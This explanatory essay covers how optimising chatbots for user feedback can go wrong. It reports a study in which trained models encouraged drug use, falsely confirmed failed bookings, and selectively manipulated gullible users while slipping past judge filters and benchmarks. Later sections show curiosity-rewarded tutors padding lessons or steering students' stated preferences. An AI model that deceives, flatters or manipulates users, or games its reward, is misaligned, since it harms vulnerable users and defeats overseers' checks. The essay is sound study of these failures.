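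Others valued the model for personal reasons. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the *Wall Street Journal* that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, helped him manage chronic pain and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. If we accept such accounts, the protests show that the model gave people something its successors did not. OpenAI partly agreed, saying that it brought GPT-4o back in 2025 because users needed time to move their creative work and preferred its warmth, and that their feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

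The protests may also reflect attachment, which can be strong whether or not the model is good for the user. About 27% of the posts in the study expressed a bond such as companionship. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) argues that research on companion chatbots supports seeing the campaign as grief over a lost model rather than a rational judgement about its abilities. The paper also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. On this view, users want to keep the model partly because of how it was trained, so their wish to keep it cannot show that the training served them well.

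By February 2026, OpenAI faced 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. The lawsuits do not establish that ChatGPT caused these events. But people briefed on the decision told the *Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI was retiring GPT-4o partly because it found the potential for harm difficult to contain, a reason its public announcement left out.

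The posts are not enough to determine which reading is right. People who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to join the campaign, and people GPT-4o had harmed may have been unable or unwilling to. Both readings can also apply to the same person, since 93 of the posts expressed both attachment and practical dependence. Thumbs ratings have the same weakness, because someone the model helped through a crisis and someone whose delusion it encouraged might both have pressed thumbs-up, and both might have protested when it disappeared. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how they fared afterwards, ideally compared with similar people who kept the model.

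OpenAI responded by offering more personalisation. Users can now choose a friendly style and adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm, and the Model Spec of October 2026 says that its tone should adapt to each person's preferences, according to Tom's Guide. A setting is a clearer request than a thumbs-up because the user chooses a tone without also rating a particular piece of advice. Developers must still ensure that a user who asks for a warmer chatbot does not get a more agreeable one.

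## Simulated users who reward harmful answers

OpenAI changed several parts of ChatGPT's training at once in April 2025, so we can't isolate the effect of thumbs ratings from that update. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had studied this effect a few months earlier in *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained small language models on ratings from simulated users, who gave high ratings to some answers that would harm a real person. They wanted to know whether a model that normally avoids such answers would start giving them, and to which users.

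### Training on simulated thumbs

Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already gone through safety training. In each round, this chatbot talked to simulated users played by a second language model, which also rated the replies from 1 to 10. Out of every 160 conversations, the ten with the highest ratings counted as thumbs-up and the ten with the lowest as thumbs-down. The researchers updated the chatbot with these examples and repeated the process with the new version until the ratings stopped rising.

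The update method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), makes replies from the thumbs-up conversations more likely and replies from the thumbs-down conversations less likely. Unlike direct preference optimisation, KTO can learn from single replies, which are what people rate when they give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Nobody shows the chatbot a harmful strategy, so it can learn one only if it happens to produce a slightly more harmful reply and gets a better rating for it.

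Another language model wrote about 128,000 opening situations, which fall into four settings:

| Setting | Situation | What the simulated user rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user struggles with something like gambling, drugs or violence and wants to give in | Encouragement to give in |
| Booking | The user wants a ticket, table or room. The booking tool always fails, but only the chatbot sees the error | Replies that do not mention the error |
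| Advice | The user is unsure whether to do something risky for the first time, such as smoking | Replies after taking the risk, because the user enjoyed it |
| Politics | The user asks for an opinion in words that hint at their own | Agreement |

In the advice setting, the simulation also estimates how likely the user is to take the risk after hearing the chatbot's first reply. The chatbot can therefore earn better ratings in the second half of the conversation by talking the user into taking the risk.

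### Before and after training

The original chatbot behaved well in almost all of these conversations, except for some in the advice setting. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings and became more extreme as training went on.

In the therapy setting, a simulated user, a chef who had promised his wife to stay off heroin after an overdose, asked about taking some before a food critic's visit. The trained chatbot called it a great idea. In one series of therapy runs, the rate of harmful replies to users who rewarded them reached 100% on the most serious topics. Williams and colleagues put the highest measurable rate across all topics at about 85%, because the language model grading the replies did not always count encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful.

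In the advice setting, the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. When a transplant patient asked whether they could skip a dose of their anti-rejection medicine, the chatbot suggested taking a break. It responded with delight when the patient said they had. In the politics setting, a user asked whether leaders sometimes need to use force, and the chatbot praised Stalin in its answer.

The booking chatbot avoided mentioning the error in three ways. It claimed the booking had gone through, carried on as if it had not tried to book yet, or cast doubt on the user's plans. In one conversation, a user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival. The original chatbot mentioned a technical problem and offered to try again. The trained one invented dates and a price of $50, then asked whether to book.

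Some of these behaviours spread to other settings. A chatbot trained only on the advice conversations also falsely told users that their bookings had succeeded.

### When only 2% of users reward harm

So far, every simulated user had rewarded harmful answers. This assumption is reasonable for bookings, since users cannot see the failed attempt, but many people in a therapy conversation would prefer an honest answer to encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. They called users "gameable" if harmful answers could win their approval, and gave the rest a different rating prompt that made them reward good advice.

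The chatbot also received notes about each user, as if it remembered earlier conversations. The notes described gameable users as gullible (one man "tends to follow suggestions without questioning") and the others as more independent.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. To illustrate this, the researchers wrote an independent and a gullible version of a user called Mateo, who had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. Both sent the same message asking for help with his anger. The chatbot praised the independent Mateo for facing the problem and offered to explore its causes. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were weak, and that his wife should be more submissive.

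The published version of the study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), states this finding more cautiously, saying that training *can* produce such targeting. In a post of the same name on the forum LessWrong, the researchers add that the rate of harmful replies to gameable users hardly depended on the share of users who were gameable. They suggest that the number of examples matters more than the percentage, just as a language model can learn about Paris from a tiny part of its training data. For a chatbot with 500 million weekly users, 2% would be 10 million people, although only some of them would discuss such problems or rate the answers.

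### When targeting pays

A calculation with simplified ratings shows why the chatbot treats the two groups differently. Suppose harmful validation gets a reward of +1 from gameable users, who make up 2% of all users, and −1 from everyone else, while a careful answer always gets 0. If the chatbot has no information about the user, harmful validation has an expected reward of 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so it should give the careful answer.

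Now suppose the chatbot has some cues c about the user, such as notes or the wording of a message. If g means that the user is gameable and n that they are not, Bayes' rule gives the odds

$$\frac{P(g \mid c)}{P(n \mid c)} = \frac{P(c \mid g)}{P(c \mid n)} \times \frac{0.02}{0.98}$$

Harmful validation raises the expected reward if these odds are above 1, meaning the user is more likely than not to be gameable. Since 0.98/0.02 is 49, a gameable user must be more than 49 times as likely as any other user to produce the cues.

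For example, suppose 40% of gameable users say they trust the chatbot completely, and 4% of other users do. This cue is ten times as common among gameable users, but it raises the probability that a user is gameable from 2% to only 17%, so the careful answer still has the higher expected reward. A second, independent cue of the same strength brings the ratio to 100 to 1 and the probability to 67%. Harmful validation now has an expected reward of about 0.67 − 0.33 = 0.34, even though a third of the users who get it will not want it.

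Even perfect targeting would raise the average reward by only 0.02 per conversation, because it affects one user in 50. A developer watching average ratings might not notice the change, but the policy that exploits these users still has the highest reward.

Training leads to much the same behaviour even if the chatbot does not carry out this calculation. It makes harmful replies more likely in conversations that resemble those where they earned high ratings, and less likely elsewhere.

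Useful personalisation also depends on telling users apart. The wheelchair used people's answers to work out whether they were harsh or forgiving, so it could ask the right number of questions. A chatbot can use similar evidence to recognise that someone is a beginner and needs a simpler explanation. Without this ability, it could neither target gameable users nor adapt to beginners. Whether it uses the ability to help or to exploit people depends on which behaviour is rewarded. Williams and colleagues compare the harmful behaviour towards gameable users to a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a model shows only in response to a particular trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors, but here the behaviour came from training on users' ratings.

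### How strong the cues have to be

The researchers also tried other cues, this time with half of the users gameable. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" had made the safety-trained chatbot more careful at first.

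Another version had no notes, and the groups' opening messages were hard to tell apart. The chatbot struggled to distinguish the groups after one message but had no trouble after two. When the openings were identical and only the user's next message could reveal their group, it made more mistakes, giving harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

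With the simple payoffs above, that last policy averages 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.275 per conversation. If only 2% of users were gameable, it would lose about 0.18 per conversation. To break even, its harmful replies would have to be 49 times as common among gameable users as among others, but they are only 3.75 times as common. A chatbot with no better cues should therefore go back to giving careful answers. Williams and colleagues likewise expect the percentages to change with the share of gameable users.

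The 2% result therefore depends on cues as clear as the notes, which practically labelled the users. A real chatbot might find equally clear cues in months of conversation, and the researchers included the notes partly to represent such histories. But the tests with subtle cues do not show that the chatbot could pick out one user in 50.

### Safety data and judge models

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing examples from two public safety datasets into every round of training. This reduced harmful behaviour only slightly, and only in some settings, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data.

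They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions of this filtering, including ones that used a detailed set of principles, a five-point harm scale, or the rejected replies as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting, and the reasons it failed differed between settings.

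In the therapy and politics settings, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned to produce them anyway. By the end of the therapy training, the judge was rejecting almost everything the chatbot wrote. The LessWrong post suggests that the chatbot extrapolated from the milder replies that the judge let through.

For example, replies might be graded from 0 (firmly against the bad habit) to 10 (enthusiastically in favour), with a judge that removes everything above 4. Among the remaining replies, gameable users give their best ratings to those at 3 or 4 and their worst to those at 0 or 1, so training moves the chatbot towards 3 or 4 and away from 0 or 1. Replies vary, so in the next round more of them land at 5 or 6. The judge discards these, but that does not make them less likely next time, and training keeps pushing the chatbot away from 0.

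Using rejected replies as negative examples should counter this, but it was not reliably better than discarding them. If the researchers' explanation is right, removing every clearly harmful example from a dataset may not be enough. Developers would also have to check whether users consistently prefer the slightly worse of two acceptable answers.

In the booking and advice settings, the judge often missed the harm. It stopped the booking chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead. When the film festival user worried about reading subtitles, the chatbot agreed that they could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer before buying a pass. This advice sounds sensible unless the reader knows that the booking tool had just failed. The judge could see the failure, and the researchers had told it that hiding errors from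 users was deceptive, but this made little difference.

### What standard tests missed

Williams and colleagues ran the trained chatbots through two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The first sycophancy test uses quiz questions to measure how much the user's guess sways the chatbot's answer. The second uses requests for feedback on an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution to measure how much the feedback changes when the user says, for example, that they like the work or wrote it themselves. In the toxicity test, the model completes each sentence 25 times, and the score is how often at least one completion is toxic. Lower scores are better on all three tests.

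| Chatbot | Sycophancy, quiz answers | Sycophancy, feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The therapy chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original. None of the test questions came from someone who seemed gullible, so they did not trigger the targeted behaviour. The booking chatbot's scores did not change, and the advice chatbot looked less sycophantic than before, although it was now talking people into taking risks.

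The chatbot trained with safety data scored better than the original on all three tests but still encouraged harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. Developers who relied on these tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

On LessWrong, a reader asked whether the tests would reveal the problem if they included notes about a gullible user. One of the researchers expected much worse scores in that case, and thought developers could feasibly run such tests regularly with every user's stored memory. The tests would probably catch only some of the harmful behaviour, because a model grading the results could miss the same subtle cases that the judge missed during training.

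Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. The researchers had a trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, and it nearly always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good. In one test, the chatbot read that thousands of doctors were certain a user would die painfully if they took methamphetamine. It wrote that the doctors were wrong and recommended the drug. Yet when the researchers asked whether recommending drug use was ever excusable, it answered that it never was. Williams and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

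### From simulated users to real ones

The most obvious objection is that the experiment involved no real people. A language model may wrongly predict how a gullible smoker would rate an answer, and in most settings the same small model played both the chatbot and the user. Williams and colleagues reply that the simulated users need to resemble only a small minority of real ones, since training can target a group as small as 2%. This is a good answer to the complaint that most people would not reward such advice, but it assumes that the minority exists, rates enough conversations and can be identified from clear cues. The experiment could not establish any of these assumptions.

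Testing the idea on people would be expensive and, in these settings, hard to justify ethically. Williams and colleagues instead cite a study by Wen and colleagues, who found that language models trained on human feedback can learn to mislead the people who evaluate them. Williams and colleagues argue that misleading evaluators should be harder than misleading a user, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will evaluate its answer. However, the evaluators in that study were judging answers to factual and coding questions, with less at stake, so the study cannot show how people in a crisis would rate advice about their own lives.

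Another objection is that the main experiments used one small model. The researchers repeated them with three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour increased in those too. All of these models are far smaller than today's leading chatbots. A larger model might resist this kind of training better, or be better at spotting users who reward harmful answers.

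The payoffs were also artificial. Deception earns the chatbot far more reward when its booking tool always fails than when it fails occasionally, and people who try something risky do not always enjoy it. Williams and colleagues accept this. They wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how often it happens in real products.

Deployed chatbots usually learn from several rewards, whereas the basic experiments used only the users' ratings. Suppose a separate safety reward takes 0.5 points off harmful validation in the earlier calculation. Harmful validation then raises the expected reward only if the user is more than 75% likely to be gameable, so the cues must favour that group by more than 147 to 1 instead of 49 to 1. With a penalty of 1 point or more, it never raises the expected reward. A strong safety reward could remove the incentive, but only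 for harm that it detects. It would do little about the chatbot that talked people out of their bookings.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) lists the experiment alongside studies in which flawed training examples or biased users made models manipulative or dishonest. The remedies it cites include rewards designed to discourage deception. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) is about measuring and detecting manipulation that targets people's vulnerabilities.

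Williams and colleagues also noticed that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm involved companies that openly trained on user feedback. One was Chai, and they think its engagement training could have contributed. The pattern is a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence that training on feedback caused the harm, since few companies disclose how they use feedback and a chatbot can give dangerous advice for other reasons.

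So many people encountered ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 that complaints spread within days. If a chatbot instead flattered only the few users who rewarded it, most people who tried to reproduce those users' complaints would get a sensible answer.

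## Rewarding an agent for getting to know its user

Williams and colleagues' chatbot treated users differently because it had notes about them and different users rewarded different answers. Chatbots trained on pooled feedback have the opposite problem of treating users alike, because a single reward model scores a reply the same way whoever is asking.

Suppose 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. If developers pool all the users' choices, the Bradley–Terry formula gives short answers a score ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher than long ones. A chatbot that only maximises this score will write short answers for everyone. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model may not help much. If the starting model writes short and long answers equally often and the penalty has a strength of 0.1, training makes short answers about 58 times as likely as long ones.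 The 40% who prefer long answers then get them less than 2% of the time.

The harm is greater when the minority has more at stake. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research which found that the reward model ignores the minority when most people slightly prefer an outcome that would hurt that minority badly.

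Developers can instead give the reward model some information about each user, or train the chatbot to ask users what it needs to know.

### Inferring tastes from past choices

Variational preference learning (VPL), the method Poddar and colleagues propose, needs several comparisons made by the same person. A neural network called an encoder turns them into z, a list of numbers that summarises the person's tastes. The reward model scores each reply given z, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns these scores into predictions of which reply the person will choose.

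A few choices leave room for doubt, so the encoder produces a probability distribution over z, written q. Training maximises

$$E_{z \sim q}\big[\log P(\text{choices} \mid z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \text{choices}) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

The first term is higher when the model predicts the person's choices well. The second term penalises differences between q and a standard bell curve, p(z), which discourages the encoder from memorising individuals.

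This can work quickly. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only the two types of user above, and each chooses their preferred length 80% of the time. A new user has a 40% chance of preferring long answers. After they choose a long answer once, Bayes' rule raises that probability to 73%, and after a second time to 91%.

Some questions reveal more about a user than others. In one of Poddar and colleagues' datasets, two kinds of user agree on the best and worst pet but disagree about the two in between, so only a question comparing the middle two can distinguish these users. Variational preference learning (VPL) can pick the questions whose answers should reveal the most about z, its latent representation of the user's preferences. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way achieved the same performance with half as many questions.

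The table shows how often reward models built on GPT-2, a small language model, predicted simulated users' choices:

| Simulated users | Pooled model | VPL |
|---|---|---|
| Two rankings of pets, all comparisons | 95% | 100% |
| Two rankings of pets, only where they conflict | 63% | 100% |
| Two users, who value helpfulness or honesty | 50% | 75% |
| Four users, each valuing a different quality | 53% | 61% |

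The 50% reflects how Poddar and colleagues chose the comparisons. They removed those on which all the users agreed, so with two users, the pair preferred opposite replies in every remaining comparison, and no pooled model could have done much better than chance. In ordinary conversations, where people agree about many replies, personalisation would help less. The gain also shrank with four users, although even four is very few compared with the variety of real tastes.

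VPL still beat the pooled model when the researchers reversed 25% of the answers it used to identify a user. When they reversed half, the answers contained no information and VPL lost its advantage.

A personalised reward model can also fail without any obvious sign. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that VPL sometimes learned to ignore z and so became a single reward model for everyone. They think this happens because people's choices are noisy and hard to summarise, while the model can already predict many of them from the text of the prompt and reply. On data about qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, VPL grouped different types of user into one cluster. Poddar and colleagues had found separate clusters on similar data, so the problem seems to depend on the model and the training.

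Kim and Kim test for this failure by reversing every choice in a user's comparisons, which creates an imaginary user with the opposite tastes, and running both sets through the encoder. If the two outputs are the same, the encoder has learned nothing about the user. When VPL worked, the average value of z for the imaginary user was roughly the original with its sign reversed. Their own method trains the encoder to produce this reversal, which they report makes the failure less common and improves predictions.

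*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) instead guides the reward model with prompts based on a persona of the user. Users could read and correct a persona written in words, which they could hardly do with a list of numbers.

### A reward for a better guess

VPL needs answers from a user before it can adapt, which Poddar and colleagues compare to a short survey of two to eight questions. CURIO (Curiosity-driven User-modeling Reward as an Intrinsic Objective), from *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), has the chatbot learn about the user during the conversation. The paper treats the conversation as a POMDP whose hidden state is the type of user.

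During training, the chatbot talks to a simulated user of a certain type, u\*. After each exchange, a second language model, called the user model, estimates the probability b(u) of every possible type from the conversation so far. The chatbot earns points if the exchange has improved this estimate. When the conversation ends, it also receives the usual reward for how well the whole conversation went. The total reward for turn t is

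$$r_t = \alpha_{\text{ext}} R^{\text{ext}}_t + \alpha_{\text{int}} R^{\text{int}}_t - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

R^ext is the usual reward, which is zero until the last turn, and R^int is the reward for learning about the user. The α values are weights, and the last term is the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Wan and colleagues tried six versions of R^int. In the table, n is the number of user types and H is the entropy of the estimate:

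| Version | Reward after each turn | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|
| DiffAcc | $\gamma\, b_{t+1}(u^*) - b_t(u^*)$ | Yes |
| DiffLogAcc | $\gamma \log b_{t+1}(u^*) - \log b_t(u^*)$ | Yes |
| DiffEnt | $H(b_t) - \gamma H(b_{t+1})$ | Yes |
| Acc | $b_{t+1}(u^*) - 1/n$ | No |
| Ent | $\log n - H(b_{t+1})$ | No |
| InfoGain | Size of the change from $b_t$ to $b_{t+1}$ | No |

Suppose a student prefers to learn either from stories or hands-on activities, and the user model starts at 50% for each. The chatbot asks which they prefer, and the probability the model gives the student's true preference rises to 90%. With γ at 0.95, DiffAcc gives 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.355. If the estimate stays at 90% on the next turn, DiffAcc gives −0.045. Acc gives 0.4 on every turn that ends with the estimate at 90%, so a chatbot trained with Acc can get more reward by prolonging the conversation.

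The entropy versions have a different weakness. If the user model assigns 90% probability to the wrong style, DiffEnt gives the same positive reward as it would for the right one, while DiffAcc gives −0.405. InfoGain rewards any change in the estimate. Moving the estimate from 50% to 90% earns about 0.37, but switching from 90% for one style to 90% for the other earns about 1.76, and the chatbot can earn this on every turn by switching back and forth.

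The potential-based versions have the form that Ng and colleagues proved leaves the best policy unchanged, so Wan and colleagues expect them only to make that policy easier to learn. In a conversation of limited length, however, the proof requires the final score to be zero, and the formulas above do not include this step. Without it, the DiffAcc rewards for ten turns add up to

$$0.95^{10}\, b_{10}(u^*) - b_0(u^*)$$

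Ending at 90% instead of 50% therefore earns an extra 0.24 points. The education experiment gave this reward a weight of 9, which raises the difference to about 2.2 points. This encourages the chatbot to identify the student even if doing so doesn't improve the lesson.

### Choosing an exercise plan

In Wan and colleagues' first experiment, a chatbot had to recommend one of eight exercise plans, such as walking in parks for someone who has an injury and likes the outdoors. The experiment used 1,000 simulated users, 800 for training and 200 for testing. Each had 20 attributes, from age to pet ownership, but only five affected which plan was right. Another language model turned the attributes into a backstory, and the simulated user answered questions based on it. The chatbot had at most six turns, including the recommendation, and the usual reward depended only on whether it chose the right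 plan.

Before reinforcement learning, the chatbot was right 54% of the time. Training on the final result alone raised this to 68.5%, and adding DiffAcc raised it to 87.5%. Even with only 200 test conversations, the 19-point gain from adding DiffAcc is very unlikely to be chance. The other accuracy and entropy versions scored between 82% and 86%, too close to DiffAcc to rank with confidence. Acc and Ent probably did well here because the six-turn limit left little room to pad the conversation.

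The chatbots also learned to ask different questions. The one trained on the final result often asked about irrelevant attributes, such as the user's name and hobbies, and Wan and colleagues suspect that it memorised which details went with which plan. It did much worse with new users than with the users it was trained on. The CURIO chatbot learned to ask whether someone was introverted or extroverted, which affects the plan. None of the chatbots learned to ask about motivation, probably because motivation only helps to choose between two of the eight plans.

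However, CURIO's user model estimated the traits that Wan and colleagues knew to be relevant, then calculated the probability of each plan from them. The reward therefore signalled at each turn which of the 20 attributes mattered, information that the other chatbot did not get. Designers who already know this could write the five questions themselves. Wan and colleagues suggest that a real service could train the user model on people's behaviour and final choices, but the experiment does not test how well CURIO works when the user model has to learn which attributes matter.

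### Stories or hands-on lessons

In the second experiment, a chatbot taught a simulated student who preferred one of the two learning styles. Each lesson lasted up to ten turns, and the usual reward measured its general quality without regard to the student's style. Gemini, a Google language model, then compared pairs of lessons. The table shows how often each version beat the chatbot trained without a curiosity reward. The middle columns split the personalisation results by the student's preferred style.

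| Version | More personalised | Style 1 | Style 2 | Better quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffLogAcc | 76% | 73% | 78% | 54% |
| DiffAcc | 57% | 63% | 51% | 28% |
| DiffEnt | 48% | 0% | 96% | 35% |
| Acc | 92% | 92% | 92% | 13% |
| Ent | 50% | 0% | 100% | 27% |
| InfoGain | 7% | 4% | 10% | 1% |

DiffLogAcc was the only version that improved personalisation without making the lessons worse. Its 54% for quality is close to a tie, but the comparison chatbot had an advantage on this measure because its reward came entirely from judgements made with the same instructions that Gemini followed.

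The Acc reward produced the most personalised lessons, but the chatbot padded them because it earned reward for every extra turn. With the entropy rewards, the chatbot learned what Wan and colleagues call "controlling behavior". It insisted on hands-on activities even when a student had asked for stories. This led the user model to assign a high probability that the student was a hands-on learner. InfoGain did worst because the chatbot caused sharp swings in the user model's estimate.

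The wheelchair updated its estimate of the user by applying Bayes' rule to what the user said, so it could not plan to shift that estimate towards a convenient answer. CURIO's user model is a language model that bases its estimate on the whole transcript, including what the teacher said, so the teacher can influence the estimate with its own words.

DiffEnt also shows that being potential-based is not enough. If its reward had been a strict hint, a fully trained chatbot would have had no reason to favour one style. A strict hint also could not have made the best policy more personalised than the quality reward already required, and that reward did not depend on learning styles. The gains must therefore come from the leftover term in the sum, from training that stopped before reaching the best policy, or from both. In practice, the reward should depend on the user's true type as well as on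 improvement over the previous turn.

Knowing a student's true type is easy in a simulation, because the researchers assign it. With real people, they would have to infer it from something the person said or did, which brings back the problem of interpreting feedback.

The chatbot without a curiosity reward also learned a shortcut. It often taught through a "role-playing video", which scored highly for quality but was neither of the two styles.

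### Scoring a reply by what happens next

CURIO rewards knowledge about the user directly. The robot in the drinks example had no such reward and asked a question only if the answer was likely to lead to a better result. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, apply that principle to language models. To score a reply, they have another language model play the user and continue the conversation for a few turns, usually two. The score of reply m is the average score of the conversations that could follow:

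$$\text{MR}(m) = E\big[\, R^*(\text{conversation so far} + m + \text{future turns}) \,\big]$$

R\* adds a score for the final result, such as whether some code works, to a rating from 0 to 1 for how interactive the conversation was. It then subtracts a penalty of up to 1 point for the amount of text the user has to read and write.

In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. In one reply, the assistant writes code straight away but makes several assumptions, including that it should remove common words, which the user did not want. In the other, it asks about these choices first. A reward for immediate helpfulness scores the code higher because it looks complete, while CollabLLM's reward scores the questions higher because the simulated conversations that follow them end with code that works.

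Wu and colleagues trained Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B model in this way and compared it with the same model instructed to ask questions. They report an average relative improvement of 18.5% on three simulated tasks, but the starting scores were low. The share of correct solutions rose from 11% to 13% in coding and from 12.5% to 16.5% in mathematics. Interactivity ratings rose much more, though interactivity was part of the reward.

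They also tested CollabLLM with 201 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, the only study in this group with real users. Each person wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original model, the model instructed to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people finished 10.4% sooner. Of those who used CollabLLM, 57% rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39% of those who used the original model. However, no independent readers judged the documents.

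People took 15.6% less time with CollabLLM than with the model instructed to ask questions. Together, the two time savings imply that the instruction alone made sessions about 6% longer than with the original model. Questions can therefore save or waste time overall, depending on how well the model chooses them. One person complained that the instructed model "asked me the same questions over and over", and another complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

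CollabLLM also sometimes asks when it doesn't need to. Wu and colleagues tested it on questions about short texts, some of them ambiguous. The original model asked for clarification on 16% of the ambiguous questions, and CollabLLM on 53%. But the original model answered 90% of the clear questions directly, and CollabLLM only 72%. If a needless question is as bad as a missed one, CollabLLM does better than the original model only when more than about a third of questions are ambiguous. If a needless question is half as bad as a missed one, CollabLLM does better when more than about a fifth are.

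CollabLLM's reward for the final result also needs a known goal. The simulated user's goal in the writing task was an existing article, and the result scored well if it resembled that article. A real person often starts without a finished version in mind, and the assistant's questions may change what they want.

### What a better profile is worth

These methods can help a chatbot find out what someone wants. It is less clear that rewarding it for doing so serves people well.

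The VPL and CURIO experiments used simulated users with fixed preferences. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that real users' traits change and may not fit categories chosen in advance. For example, a student might want stories in a history lesson and experiments in a physics lesson, but a user model with only two types has to treat one of these requests as misleading evidence about the other.

Simulated users also answer personal questions without getting annoyed or suspicious. CURIO's reward doesn't penalise the chatbot for the effort users spend answering, although the limit on turns forces it to choose which questions to ask. CollabLLM reflects that effort better because it penalises longer text, but it gives a question about someone's health the same penalty as an equally long question about fonts.

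Rewarding a chatbot for learning about its user can threaten privacy, because the most informative questions can be the most intrusive. The five useful attributes in the exercise task included injuries and socioeconomic status, which the chatbot could partly infer from the user's occupation. CURIO gives the chatbot the same reward whether the user shares such a fact deliberately or reveals it by accident. A designer could subtract points for sensitive questions, or reward the chatbot only for information that changes its advice. Wan and colleagues mention privacy and transparency as topics for future work.

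A detailed profile can also be used to exploit someone, as the chatbot that targeted gullible users showed. VPL learns whatever a person tends to choose. If someone reliably chooses flattery, a more accurate z will make the reward model score flattery more highly for that person, even if the pooled model penalised it.

A chatbot that doesn't manipulate its user can still get to know them without serving them well. With DiffAcc, the user model could identify the student's preferred style by the third turn more than 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the chatbot without a curiosity reward. Yet Gemini rated the DiffAcc lessons more personalised in only 57% of comparisons, and better in quality in only 28%. The chatbot had learned to ask about the student's style much better than it had learned to teach in it. The experiment also did not measure how much students learned, and a student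 who prefers stories may still learn more from practice.

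## Why feedback and the user's interests diverge

A chatbot can predict exactly what its user will approve of and still leave that user worse off. "The user's interests" can mean what is good for the user, such as better health, or what the user would endorse if they knew the facts and could look back. Feedback can fail to measure either, and several of the reasons would remain even if the rating buttons were well designed.

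### What a rating leaves out

People usually rate advice before they have acted on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that such a rating depends on the user's expectations of the outcome, which the chatbot can influence. A shopping assistant that exaggerates how good a television is gets a good rating before the customer takes the television home and finds out what it is really like. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once someone is rewarded for raising it.

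Users sometimes never find out that a task failed. Williams and colleagues' simulated customers could not see that the booking tool had failed, so their ratings reflected how pleasant the conversation was, even though they had no ticket.

The people who supply the feedback may also be unusual. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but individual averages ranged from one minute to almost 28. A reward that counted minutes would give the heaviest user about 27 times as much influence as the lightest. The differences are probably larger among ordinary users, who have no such instruction.

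What people do on impulse can also conflict with what they want on reflection, and an agent can change what they want. More data would not solve either problem, because the resulting errors tend to be in the same direction instead of cancelling out.

### A user with two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) begin *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* with a party guest who has almost emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away, even while reaching for another crisp, but the host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl.

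Kleinberg and colleagues model someone scrolling through items such as posts or videos. The user has an impulsive side, called system 1, and a thoughtful side, called system 2. Each item is worth v̄ on average to system 2 and takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. But each item also appeals to system 1 with probability p, which they call the content's moreishness, and when it does, the user moves on to the next item automatically.

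The user's expected benefit S, as judged by system 2, and the expected number of items T are

$$E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

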